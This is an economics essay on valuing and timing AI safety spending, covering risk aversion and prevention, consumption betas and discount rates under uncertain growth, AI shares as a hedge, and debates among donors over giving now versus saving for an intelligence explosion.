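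Market insurance can cover only some of these losses. An insurer can pay for one company's accident because its other customers had none that year, but it cannot pay everyone at once. For losses that hit everyone together, governments therefore have to rely mostly on preparation and prevention. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) studies both for whole countries. For smaller accidents, insurance may encourage prevention. Ehrlich and Becker found that market insurance replaces self-insurance but can accompany more self-protection. An AI company whose premium fell whenever it made accidents less likely would have an extra reason to prevent them.

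### Why cautious people may spend less on prevention

More risk-averse people always want more self-insurance, provided that it works reliably. In the standard model, η measures both risk aversion and how fast extra consumption loses value. Suppose someone has $200 and a 10 percent chance of losing $100, and each dollar spent on preparation reduces the loss by $8. A dollar saves only 80 cents on average, so someone who doesn't mind risk should keep it. But at η = 2, a dollar matters four times as much to someone with $100 as to someone with $200. The net gain of $7 after a loss then counts as 0.1 × 4 × 7, or 2.8, while the dollar wasted if there is no loss counts as only 0.9, so the dollar is worth spending.

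Prevention is less straightforward. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives an example in which a person with $200 has a 65 percent chance of losing $100 and can pay $30 to reduce that chance to 35 percent.

| | Without prevention | With prevention |
|---|---|---|
| No loss | $200 (35% chance) | $170 (65% chance) |
| Loss | $100 (65% chance) | $70 (35% chance) |

Average wealth is $135 with or without prevention, and the variance, the usual measure of risk, is also the same in both cases. But prevention makes the worst outcome worse, because the person has paid $30 and may still lose the $100. At η = 1, facing the risk without prevention is as good as having $127 for certain, and prevention lowers this to $125. At η = 2, prevention lowers it from $121 to $113, so a more risk-averse person has more reason to refuse. Ehrlich and Becker had already noticed that self-protection,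 unlike insurance, does not move income from good outcomes to bad ones.

If the loss is unlikely to begin with, risk aversion usually favours prevention. Suppose the same person can pay $5 to lower the chance of loss from 10 to 5 percent. Average wealth stays at $190, but at η = 2 the certain equivalent rises from $182 to $185. Peter credits Jullien, Salanié and Salanié with the general result that greater risk aversion increases prevention only if the probability of loss is below some threshold. The threshold depends on people's preferences, so it is hard to measure.

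The case for prevention also depends on when people pay for it. If the person in Peter's example pays the $30 out of the previous year's income of $200, the worst outcome in the year of danger stays at $100. At η = 2, the benefit of prevention is then 1.7 times its cost. Courbage and colleagues report Mario Menegatti's similar finding that people who dislike very bad outcomes may spend more on prevention when they pay before the danger arrives. AI safety spending mostly fits this case, although people who expect to be much richer when the danger arrives have a reason to delay paying.

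Risk-averse people may avoid unreliable self-insurance, because if it fails they lose both the money and the property. But if spending to prevent extinction fails, nobody is left to regret the expense. In the standard model, wellbeing is proportional to the probability of survival, so a programme that is certain to lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is exactly as good as one with a 10 percent chance of lowering it by a full point.

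Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and economists have found no general rule for how people should respond to such uncertainty. Peter cites one study in which people who dislike unknown probabilities spend more on prevention, and another that gives conditions under which they spend less. He also describes a proof by George Sweeney and Randolph Beard that, for any two people with different attitudes to risk, the first would spend more on some kind of prevention and the second would spend more on another. So society can't work out how much to spend on AI safety just by deciding to be more cautious.

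### Why the discount rate depends on when a project pays

Insurance is valuable because it pays when people need money most. Economists apply the same idea to projects through the consumption beta, written β in what follows. It is the percentage by which a project's payoff is higher when total consumption turns out 1 percent higher. A payoff that doesn't depend on consumption has a β of 0, and one that is larger when people are poorer has a negative β. The discount rate is then

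r = safe rate + β × risk premium

In *The climate beta*, Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) put the safe rate in the United States over the past 150 years at about 1.6 percent and the risk premium at about 4.8 percentage points. A project with a β of 1 should therefore return 6.4 percent on average, and one with a β of 2, 11.2 percent. If β is −0.5, the required return is −0.8 percent, so people should accept getting back less than they paid on average, as they do when they insure a house.

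An analyst who uses one discount rate for all projects overvalues those that pay off in good times and undervalues those that pay off in bad times. Gollier's *The welfare cost of ignoring the beta* (2021) examines the welfare loss from this mistake. A government can make a project's risk negligible by spreading it over millions of taxpayers, which would justify a single rate, but only if the risk is unrelated to the rest of national income. An AI disaster could make most taxpayers poorer at the same time.

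### The climate beta

Economists have debated for years whether climate policy has a positive or a negative β. Discount rates matter especially for climate policy because many of its benefits arrive so late. According to the Global Risk Institute, suggested rates range from about 1 percent (Nicholas Stern) to almost 5 percent (Christian Gollier and William Nordhaus). Preventing $1 billion of damage a century from now is worth $370 million today at 1 percent but only $7.6 million at 5 percent.

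Martin Weitzman pointed out that climate policy need not resemble either a safe bond or an ordinary investment, and later argued that cutting emissions protects the economy against catastrophe. As Money and Banking's *Climate Finance* explains, he and Robert Barro consider disasters severe enough to reduce consumption sharply. Cutting emissions then helps most when people are poor, so its β is negative. Nordhaus's simulations led him to the opposite conclusion. Faster economic growth raises both incomes and emissions, so the hottest futures tend to be rich ones, and cutting emissions helps most when people are rich.

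Dietz and colleagues use a simple model to show that the two sides are uncertain about different things. Suppose that climate damage, as a share of output, rises with the square of warming. If the only unknown is how fast technology improves, 1 percent more output makes avoiding a tonne of emissions about 2 percent more valuable, so β is about 2. β would be about 1 if the damage from a given amount of warming did not grow with output.

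Suppose instead that the only unknown is how strongly the climate responds to emissions. If the damage turns out to be 6 percent of output rather than 5, consumption is about 1 percent lower but the benefit of avoiding a tonne is 20 percent higher, so β is about −19.

To combine these uncertainties, Dietz and colleagues took Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy and removed a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from emissions in 2015. They ran the model 50,000 times with different values for ten uncertain quantities. These are some of their estimates of β, assuming that governments do little to cut emissions:

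| What is uncertain | Benefits in 2025 | Benefits in 2115 | Benefits in 2215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary changes in productivity growth | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| The same, plus how much the planet warms | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| All ten quantities | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

The estimates stay positive even though the simulations include a small chance of extreme warming and severe damage. But the estimates depend on how damage grows with income, and Dietz and colleagues describe the evidence on that as very thin.

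Economists also disagree about how much a β of 1 should add to the discount rate. American share prices suggest a risk premium of about 5 percentage points. The standard formula, which multiplies risk aversion by the variance of consumption growth, gives only 0.2 points in these simulations. Dietz and colleagues prefer the larger figure because they think the formula leaves out rare disasters and other important risks.

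Climate policy with a high β has a higher discount rate, but it also gains more from economic growth, so its average benefit is larger. In a growing economy with ordinary levels of risk, the larger benefit outweighs the higher rate. Dietz and colleagues therefore warn against applying the higher rate to benefits calculated without allowing for growth.

AI safety has the same two kinds of uncertainty. If the main uncertainty is how powerful AI will become, and more powerful AI creates both more wealth and more danger, safety work brings the largest benefits in rich futures. It brings the largest benefits in poor futures if the main uncertainty is how often AI systems of a given ability will cause disasters. But the range of possible growth rates is much wider for AI. In the climate simulations, the initial trend in productivity growth averages 1.6 percent a year with a standard deviation of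 0.9 percentage points, whereas AI could lead to either ordinary growth or growth of 30 percent a year.

### Discounting when nobody knows the growth rate

As an illustration, suppose consumption per person will grow either 2 or 30 percent a year, with equal probability, and will keep growing at that rate. Let ρ be 1 percent and η be 2. Average growth is 16 percent, so the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 1 + 2 × 16, or 33 percent. That is far too high for a payoff that is the same in both cases. With continuous compounding, a certain dollar in T years is worth

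PV = e^(−0.01T) × [½ × e^(−0.04T) + ½ × e^(−0.60T)]

For ten years this is 0.905 × (0.335 + 0.001), or about 30 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 11.9 percent. At 33 percent the dollar would be worth less than 4 cents. The rate falls further for payoffs that take longer to arrive:

| Years until the payoff | Discount rate for a certain payoff | Share of its value that comes from the slow-growth case |
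|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.1% | 64% |
| 5 | 17.7% | 94% |
| 10 | 11.9% | 99.6% |
| 30 | 7.3% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 5.7% | nearly 100% |

After ten years of fast growth, people consume 20 times as much as today, and an extra dollar adds one four-hundredth as much wellbeing as it does now. After ten years of slow growth, it still adds about two thirds as much. For payoffs ten or more years away, an analyst can therefore ignore the fast-growth case almost entirely. The discount rate is then the 5 percent that suits slow growth, plus about 69/T percentage points to account for the 50 percent chance that slow growth doesn't happen, where T is the number of years until the payoff. This adds 6.9 points over ten years and 2.3 over thirty.

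Even people who are fairly confident of explosive growth should discount a guaranteed payoff at a much lower rate than average growth implies. If the boom has a 90 percent chance of happening, the Ramsey rule with average growth gives a discount rate of 55 percent, but the correct rate is 28 percent for a payoff ten years away and 13 percent for one thirty years away.

These figures depend on growth staying at one rate. If the growth rate were drawn at random each year, good and bad years would partly balance out, and the rate would be 29.1 percent for every horizon. Actual growth would probably fall between these two cases, since an AI boom could start late or end early.

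If people save as much as they want and there are no taxes, capital returns 5 percent a year in the slow economy and 61 percent in the boom. After ten years, a dollar invested today grows to $1.65 in the slow economy or $446 in the boom, an average of $224. But most of that average comes from the boom, when people have little use for extra money. A safety programme that is certain to prevent $3.29 of property damage per dollar in ten years is therefore as good as the investment. An analyst who used the average return on capital as the test would require the programme to prevent $224 of damage per dollar.

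The 33 percent rate is correct for safety projects whose payoff grows in proportion to consumption, such as one that prevents the loss of a small, fixed share of output. This payoff has a β of 1 and is about 16 times larger in the boom than in the slow economy.

### Which safety benefits work like insurance

The growth rate alone doesn't show who will need the money. A catastrophe could make people poor even in a growing economy, and workers could lose their wages while average consumption rises. For each of several situations, the next table gives today's value of one dollar received in ten years if that situation occurs, using the same preferences as before.

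| Situation after ten years | Consumption compared with today | Value today of the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth | 1.2 times | 61 cents |
| Slow growth, then a catastrophe that halves consumption | 0.6 times | $2.43 |
| Boom | 20 times | 0.2 cents |
| Boom, then a catastrophe that halves consumption | 10 times | 0.9 cents |
| Boom, for a household whose wages fell 5% a year | 0.6 times | $2.46 |

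Preparing for a catastrophe when growth is slow is the clearest case of insurance. Suppose the catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening, and each dollar spent on emergency supplies today would give survivors $5 of goods. Each dollar spent then returns only 50 cents on average, much less than an ordinary investment. But if each dollar of survivors' goods is valued at $2.43 today, the return is worth 0.1 × 5 × $2.43, or about $1.21, which justifies buying the supplies.

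If the same catastrophe followed a boom, people would lose half of what they had but still be ten times as rich as they are now, so a dollar's worth of supplies would matter little to them. This assumes that they could still buy what they needed. If the catastrophe destroyed farms and supply chains, a stored meal could be worth far more than its present price, however rich people had been before.

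Support for workers who lose their jobs has a positive β when measured against total consumption, because it pays out in a boom. An analyst who looked only at the average would therefore discount it at up to 61 percent. But households with falling wages have a negative discount rate, as in the earlier example, so the support works like insurance for them. Safety measures that prevented the loss of wages would be just as valuable to these households, even if the measures made little difference to the owners of AI companies.

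### Counting survival directly

The table does not apply to survival, because survival's value in dollars changes with people's wealth. In the earlier example, each person values survival at $6.72 million today. Suppose, for now, that survivors get the same total wellbeing from life in both economies. In the slow economy, an extra dollar adds two thirds as much wellbeing after ten years as it does now, so survival is then worth 1.49 times as many dollars as today. In the boom, it is worth 403 times as many dollars after ten years.

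| Growth | Value of survival in ten years | Value today of a dollar in that situation | Value today of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $10 million | 61 cents | $6.1 million |
| Boom | $2.7 billion | 0.22 cents | $6.1 million |

The present value is the same because, as in the two-period example, the higher price of survival and the lower value of a dollar cancel out. Only the discount for pure time preference remains, which takes 10 percent off $6.72 million over ten years. Lowering the risk of extinction in the tenth year by one percentage point is therefore worth about $61,000 per person, whichever economy people expect.

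An analyst who works in dollars throughout needs a separate discount rate for survival to get the same answer. Survival has a β of 2, equal to η. Its average value in ten years is $1.36 billion, and the correct discount rate is 54 percent. Discounting at 33 percent gives $50 million, about eight times too much. It is simpler to measure the change in survival in wellbeing and convert it to dollars once, at today's prices.

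Survivors of a boom would enjoy life somewhat more, by about 12 percent at η = 2 with Jones's value of life, so preventing extinction is slightly more valuable just before a boom than in a stagnant economy. In this respect safety spending is the opposite of insurance, which is worth most when people would otherwise be poor.

The probability of extinction may also differ between the two economies. If AI could kill everyone only if it were powerful enough to cause a boom, nearly all the benefit of preventing extinction would come in the boom. An analyst who discounted today's value of survival at the boom's 61 percent rate would put it at about $15,000 per person instead of $6.1 million, and would miss almost the entire case for safety spending.

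### AI shares as a hedge for households

People who fear that AI will take their jobs can buy shares in AI companies. If their wages disappear because AI succeeds, the shares should rise and replace some of the lost income. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) uses this idea to explain why investors pay so much for AI companies. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but he explains in a preface that AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline. An earlier version, described in *Prompts-to-Paper*, also presents technology shares as a partial hedge against AI making people's skills less valuable.

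In the 2026 model, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less. AI companies' share of all dividends also rises from 15 to 32 percent, so their dividends more than triple. With risk aversion of 4, a dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the advance, so investors will pay more for shares that pay dividends then. If the advance has a 1 percent chance each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividends and other shares 13.3 times.

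Households with this protection earn a lower return if the advance never comes. The protection is also incomplete, because founders and early investors keep many of the most valuable stakes, and some future AI companies don't exist yet. The market evidence is weak. Since 2015, the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50 percent more than the broader S&P 500. But the paper acknowledges that higher profits explain part of the difference and that both indexes contain AI companies.

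AI shares can protect a household against losing its wages but not against extinction, and the risk of extinction makes them a less useful hedge. If a fifth of the advances in the model killed everyone, the price of AI shares would fall from 26.5 to 20.5 times dividends, because nobody would be left to receive dividends after those advances. The same risk makes safety research more valuable, because the research lowers the probability of extinction.

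The shares also protect only their owners, by giving them a larger claim on what AI produces, whereas research that prevents a disaster helps everyone, including people with no savings. A household may reasonably both buy shares and fund research, and a foundation that funds AI safety has to weigh similar considerations when it decides what to own.

Chen also argues that the lack of good hedges could lead households to block AI that would benefit society overall. If households could trade stakes in all AI companies, they would share the gains and stop objecting. Chen warns in his preface that this result is incorrect as written and holds only without extinction risk. The problem is that the model gives every living household negative wellbeing and sets extinction at zero, so extinction counts as an improvement. In a model that treated extinction as a loss, households might still reject dangerous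 AI even if they owned as much of it as they wanted.

Government transfers could protect people who own no shares. In another of the paper's examples, AI raises total consumption tenfold but cuts the typical household's share from 70 percent to 3.5 percent, so the household's consumption halves. If the government then taxed AI owners' consumption at 30 percent, wasted 27 percent of the revenue and gave the rest to the household, the household would still consume 3.5 times as much as it did before AI. This policy would work like insurance with no advance payment, as long as the government could still tax the owners of AI.

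## Should AI safety donors spend now or invest?

A donor who has set aside $10 million for AI safety still has to decide when to give it away. If she invests it for a few years, she can pay for more research later, but that research may come too late.

The return on capital cancelled out of the test for society as a whole, because survival becomes worth more dollars as people get richer, but it still matters for this donor. She is choosing between safety work now and safety work later, and if her money grows tenfold while research costs the same, she can buy ten times as much research later. Her $10 million is also too little to affect the return, whereas a whole society that saved more could make capital so plentiful that it earned less.

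Part of the donor's return may come at other people's expense. In the earlier illustration based on Maresca's model, savers, including the donor, earned 12 percent a year while society gained only 3 percent. AI safety benefits if the other 9 percentage points come from people who would have spent the money on something else. But if she buys shares from another safety donor just before the price doubles, she makes the gain the other donor would have made, and the two have no more money between them than if they hadn't traded.

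### A rule for waiting one year

Let r be the donor's return over the next year, q the chance that the opportunity disappears during that year, and m what a dollar achieves next year relative to a dollar today. An invested dollar grows to 1 + r, the opportunity is still there with probability 1 − q, and each dollar then achieves m. She should wait if

(1 + r)(1 − q)m > 1

If the return is 40 percent, q is 10 percent and m is 0.8, the left side is 1.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.008, so waiting is almost exactly as good as giving now.

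An opportunity can also disappear without an AI catastrophe. Parliament may pass a law before a campaign can improve it, the researchers may take other jobs, or the donor may lose interest. The effectiveness m falls if other donors fund the best projects first. It rises if AI makes research cheaper or the donor learns which projects work.

| Chance of losing the opportunity (q) | Effectiveness next year (m) | Return needed to justify waiting |
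|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 39% |
| 10% | 1.2 | −7% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 56% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 186% |

A donor who fails this test may still have a reason to wait longer. If AI will be able to do safety research in three years but not in one, m could fall at first and then jump. So she should also compare giving now with waiting several years.

A donor can go wrong by averaging r and m separately. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of an AI boom in which her money grows tenfold, but so much other money enters the field that each dollar achieves only a tenth as much. Without a boom, her money and its effectiveness stay the same. Waiting is as good as giving now in both cases. But her average growth factor is 5.5 and the average effectiveness is 0.55, and multiplying them makes waiting look about three times as good as giving now.

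### Patient philanthropy

Some donors care about people in the distant future as much as about people today. Most savers are less patient, which helps keep interest rates up, so a patient donor can earn a high return for a delay she hardly minds. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes Philip Trammell's earlier models of such "patient philanthropy", in which the donor faces a constant interest rate and diminishing returns to giving, and has a low discount rate that allows for existential risk.

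A donor can use a simple model to work out how much of her fund to spend each year. Let d be the yearly rate at which her spending loses value through delay, including the risk that it comes too late. Let θ (theta) measure how fast the returns to spending diminish. At θ = 1, doubling her yearly spending halves what an extra dollar achieves.

Her timing is right when she cannot do better by moving a dollar from one year to the next. Moving it earns r and loses d, so what an extra dollar achieves has to fall by r − d a year. That happens if her spending grows at (r − d)/θ. If she spends a share s of her fund each year, the fund grows at r − s. For the fund to keep pace with her spending, the two growth rates must be equal, which gives

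s = r − (r − d)/θ

| Return (r) | Discount rate (d) | θ = 0.7 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | keep waiting | 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 10% | 12% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 1% | keep waiting | 1% | 15.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 1.4% | 10% | 20% |

At θ = 1, the return doesn't affect how fast a donor should spend. A higher return gives her more to spend later, but each dollar then achieves proportionally less. A higher return is a reason to spend more slowly only if θ is below 1. If θ is 2, a donor who expects to be very rich later should spend more now, while each dollar still achieves a lot.

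The patient donor's d of 1 percent suits someone who expects her money to be useful for centuries. But if dangerous AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, and safety spending is useless afterwards, d is at least 10 percent.

### Models with a date for AI

Michael Dickens adds an uncertain arrival date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*. All AI safety donors in his model act together and decide once a decade how much to spend on research. If they have paid for enough research by the time AGI arrives, everyone survives and they can use the remaining money for other good purposes. If they haven't, everyone dies. Nobody knows beforehand how much research is enough.

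When Dickens wrote, surveys suggested a median arrival date for AGI of about 2050. With that date, the best rate of spending peaks at 3 percent of capital a year. If the median date is a century away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and about 1 percent a year after that. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5 percent a year in the first decade, then 1 to 2 percent if AGI still hasn't arrived.

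These rates are low partly because the donors value leftover money. In an earlier draft, leftover money was worth nothing, and the donors spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything at once. Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so the donors gain nothing by starting early to build a field. In the comments, he guessed that donors focused on the long-term future were probably spending too slowly.

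Cook and Corlouer find much higher spending rates, from 5 to 35 percent of capital a year. They model a single funder who cares only about the chance that AGI goes well, so leftover money has no value. The funder buys research and influence over AI developers. Doubling a year's research spending produces 23 percent more research, which corresponds to a θ of 0.7. Influence loses half its strength in under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

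The next table gives the approximate share of capital that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

The last row varies most because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, the first dollars raise that chance very little, and spending becomes effective only after a lot of research has accumulated. A funder with eight years has to spend quickly to reach that point, while one with decades can save first.

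Cook and Corlouer also test a case in which the funder learns shortly beforehand exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend a reserve on last-minute work. Spending 10 percent of the money over the final six months improves the result by 36 percent, and spending 20 percent over the final year improves it by 56 percent. Money held until just before AGI can therefore be very useful, but surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also raises the best rate of spending before the warning.

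Higher returns aren't a reason to wait in Cook and Corlouer's model either. When they assume that the funder's capital grows more slowly, the best rate of spending falls. But the results depend on around 40 inputs that Cook estimated, and he writes that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more".

Several of those inputs are now out of date. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion held by donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Of that, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after they published. Their middle date for AGI, 2040, matched the median forecast on Metaculus at the time, but many forecasters now expect AGI much sooner, so the 2030 column is more relevant. They also assumed that capital would grow by 20 percent a year at first and slow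 to 8.5 percent. Both rates are far below the recent growth of fortunes made in AI.

The model also assumes that the funder's capital grows smoothly, whereas much of the new money for AI safety will come from people who have not yet started giving. Cook and Corlouer tried a version with a steady inflow of new funders and doubted that it would change their recommendations much. But donors expect a much larger inflow in 2026 than Cook and Corlouer had in mind.

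### MacAskill's case for waiting

The philosopher William MacAskill and the AI researcher Tom Davidson, who both work at the research organisation Forethought, make the case for waiting in its conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, dated 30 July 2026. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly make AI more capable. The two discuss why a donor who expects one could see her investments grow 10 to 100 times, and why most philanthropic money should be spent during the explosion rather than before it.

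An investment that grows tenfold returns 26 percent a year if it takes ten years, or 115 percent if it takes three. In either case, waiting is better if a dollar spent later achieves more than a tenth as much as a dollar spent today, after allowing for the chance that it comes too late.

MacAskill and Davidson also give reasons why money spent later might achieve more. A charity that wants to grow today has to find, train and manage staff. If AI could replace human workers, a donor could pay for the equivalent of thousands of researchers without hiring anyone, and direct them to defences against engineered diseases, information security, or interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Prices would change quickly as intellectual work became abundant, and donors could find bargains if they adapted faster than large institutions.

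They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. One likely reason is that someone with $20,000 can give it all to the best project she knows, while someone with $1 billion soon runs out of excellent projects and has to fund weaker ones.

Forethought lists several objections to waiting. New donors could fund everything worthwhile, a richer world could offer worse opportunities, and too much money could attract people who mainly want to be paid. Donors may also change their values while they wait. If a donor invests for ten years and has a 5 percent chance each year of losing interest in AI safety, there is a 40 percent chance that the cause never receives her money. She could guard against this by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a fixed purpose.

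### Manifund's reply

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) disagrees with MacAskill mainly about how much to give soon. In a draft that Manifund saw, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5 percent of her current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund would give 30 to 50 percent. Manifund distributes donations, so it would benefit if donors gave sooner, and its suggestions include giving $100 million to its own programme.

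Over the nearly three and a half years from August 2026, spending 5 percent of today's budget works out to about 1.5 percent a year, and spending 30 to 50 percent works out to between 9 and 15 percent a year. Both rates are below the 25 to 35 percent a year in Cook and Corlouer's model when the median arrival date is 2030. A donor whose money is in an American private foundation would also find it hard to spend only 1.5 percent a year, because these foundations normally have to pay out 5 percent every year.

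Manifund argues that organisations need time to work out what to do, find out whether anyone needs it, and earn the trust of others. Suppose a research group with a budget of $5 million can at most double its budget each year without doing worse work. With steady support, it can use $40 million a year after three years. If its donors wait three years and then offer it $40 million, it can use only $10 million in the first year.

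MacAskill partly agrees. Manifund quotes him as saying that spending that allows a donor to give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time will often look best of all. Manifund replies that most good grants today already do this, because they build organisations and teach donors what works. If AI could do the work of an organisation's staff, early grants would matter less for this purpose. But MacAskill worries that good philanthropy may depend on real-world lessons that can only be learned one after another, however many AI researchers a donor can pay for. If so, donors have to start giving early.

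Manifund also objects to MacAskill's suggestion that a donor could have an "aligned AI" run her foundation. A donor who waits for such an AI, then gives it hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe, is relying on the problem already being solved by then. Manifund would rather use AI for good while people still have some control over it.

The two sides also disagree about how many good opportunities exist now. MacAskill would fund the best ones, which he estimates at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks this is far too low and points to elections, since whoever governs the United States during an intelligence explosion will make important decisions. Manifund expects spending on the 2026 election to reach $20 billion. That figure shows that politics can absorb a lot of money, but it doesn't measure how much another dollar would improve the result.

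### How much other donors will give

Manifund's main argument is that other donors' money will grow just as fast. Suppose a donor's $1 billion would be half of all philanthropic funding this year. Other people hold stakes in AI companies that they cannot sell yet, and will eventually give $100 billion a year from them at today's values. If she waits until AI investments have grown tenfold, she will have $10 billion, but the others will give $1 trillion a year, so her share of the funding will fall from half to about 1 percent.

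The tenfold return does not affect this result, because it multiplies everyone's money equally. Her share falls if she waits because the others, who cannot give yet, will be able to give by then. The example supports giving now even if AI investments grow a hundredfold, as long as her impact depends only on her share of the total.

Future funding for AI safety is very uncertain. Donations to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 probably total $1 billion to $2 billion. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held on 9 July 2026, that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with Anthropic have perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets. He considers it plausible that they will give away about 10 percent a year, or $40 billion, across all causes. He warns that both numbers are rough because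 the assets depend on the value of two companies.

The political theorist Rob Reich replies that rich people have usually given only 1 to 1.5 percent of their wealth a year, even during earlier waves of philanthropy. He worries that much of the new money will sit in donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to charities. Berger is less worried because he believes these funds pay out about 20 percent a year on average. Reich accepts averages of 15 to 20 percent but says some accounts may still pay out nothing for decades.

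The next table gives illustrative comparisons between investing a dollar until it has grown tenfold and giving it now. A figure above 1 means waiting is better. The last two rows assume that AI safety receives $1.5 billion a year now, that the $400 billion also grows tenfold, and that a tenth of what its owners give goes to AI safety.

| Case | Yearly funding now | Yearly funding later | Value of waiting at θ = 1 | Value of waiting at θ = 0.7 |
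|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's example | $2 billion | $1,000 billion | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| New donors give 10% a year | $1.5 billion | $41.5 billion | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| New donors give 1.5% a year | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion | 2.0 | 3.2 |

With Berger's yearly figure and Cook and Corlouer's θ for research, waiting and giving now are almost equally good. If new donors are as slow as Reich fears, waiting is clearly better. Giving now looks overwhelmingly better in Manifund's example, but that example uses more than twice Berger's figure and counts all of this giving as competition.

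The table leaves out the risk that the money comes too late. A 50 percent chance of that would halve all the figures for waiting, so waiting would match or beat spending now only in the last row. The table also assumes that a dollar buys as much research later as it does now. If AI made research ten times cheaper, the figures at θ = 0.7 would double. The figures at θ = 1 would stay the same, because everyone else's money would also buy ten times as much research, making each additional piece of research a tenth as valuable.

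### Preventing disaster or shaping what follows

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects MacAskill's position much more bluntly than Manifund does. According to a comment under Carol N's forum post, he thinks donors who expect an intelligence explosion should spend their money as quickly as possible to make it go well. He expects that afterwards, either people will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and money will be plentiful.

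Carol N answers that MacAskill has a different goal. He believes that if humanity survives, some possible futures are far better than others, and that steering towards the best ones matters more than preventing extinction. A donor who shares this view loses less by waiting, because she may learn during the explosion how to influence what comes next.

Under the waiting rule, donors who agree about markets can make opposite decisions because they have different goals. Suppose that money grows tenfold before the explosion and that a dollar then achieves 30 percent as much as it does now, provided it is not too late. A donor who wants to prevent extinction might think there is an 80 percent chance that it will be too late. Waiting is then worth 0.6 times as much as giving now (10 × 0.2 × 0.3). If a donor who wants to shape the future puts that chance at 20 percent, waiting is worth 2.4 times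 as much as giving now.

Reich argues in Asterisk that if AI brings abundance within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes will need donations afterwards, so donors who expect this have a reason to give faster. The argument applies less to MacAskill's aim, since wealth alone would not determine who governs or what people do with the new technology.

Some preparations also take too long to leave until the explosion. The commenter who quotes Mowshowitz gives two examples, growing crops in conditions like a nuclear winter and building pilot factories. Cheap researchers would not make crops grow faster. The commenter also expects the danger of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher shortly before AGI.

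### Investing in AI companies to pay for safety

Donors who wait also have to decide what to own. *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don’t give now*, an online post from around 2019, argued for holding shares in companies that might lead AI research, or a broad index fund, and giving the profits away later. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over years. By one definition, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A commenter pointed out that after those four years, donors might have twice as much money but only a year or two left to spend it on safety.

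Commenters linked the proposal to mission hedging, which means buying investments that pay most when the donor's cause needs money most. A donor worried about dangerous AI would buy AI shares because they should rise if AI advances quickly. This hedge can be worth buying even if markets price AI companies fairly, or if the shares return somewhat less on average than other investments.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares double in value if progress is fast and fall by half if it is slow, so they gain 25 percent on average. Another fund gains 30 percent in both cases. The next table shows how much a dollar put into each investment achieves on average. One unit is what a dollar of spending achieves when progress is slow.

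| What a dollar achieves if progress is fast | AI shares | Other fund |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much as if it is slow | 2.25 | 1.95 |
| The same | 1.25 | 1.30 |
| Half as much | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Mission hedging works in the first row, where faster progress makes safety spending more urgent. But most of the new donors' wealth is already in AI companies. If these companies succeed, safety projects may have more money than they can use well, as in the last row. If the companies fail while AI remains dangerous, safety projects may be short of money. A donor who thinks this second outcome is likely should own assets other than AI shares, so that she can still give if the other donors can't.

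Employees and founders of AI companies often have no such choice because they cannot sell their shares yet, but they could still borrow. In *When should an effective altruist donate*, MacAskill asked whether donors with very good opportunities should take out loans to give more now and less later. With q at 10 percent and m at 0.8, borrowing for a year would do at least as much good as waiting if the interest rate were no higher than 39 percent. But a loan against shares in one company is risky. If the shares lose most of their value, the donor may have to sell them to repay the lender and have nothing left to give.

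Owning AI shares can also distort a donor's judgement about which safety work to support. Suppose a foundation holds $1 billion of them and is considering a $10 million campaign for strict testing rules, which would lower the value of its shares by 5 percent. The campaign would cost the foundation $60 million, including $50 million in lost share value that it could have given to other safety projects. The foundation might therefore refuse a grant that it would have made if it owned government bonds. But if the shares fall only because profits move from AI companies to their customers, the foundation's loss is not a loss to society as a whole.

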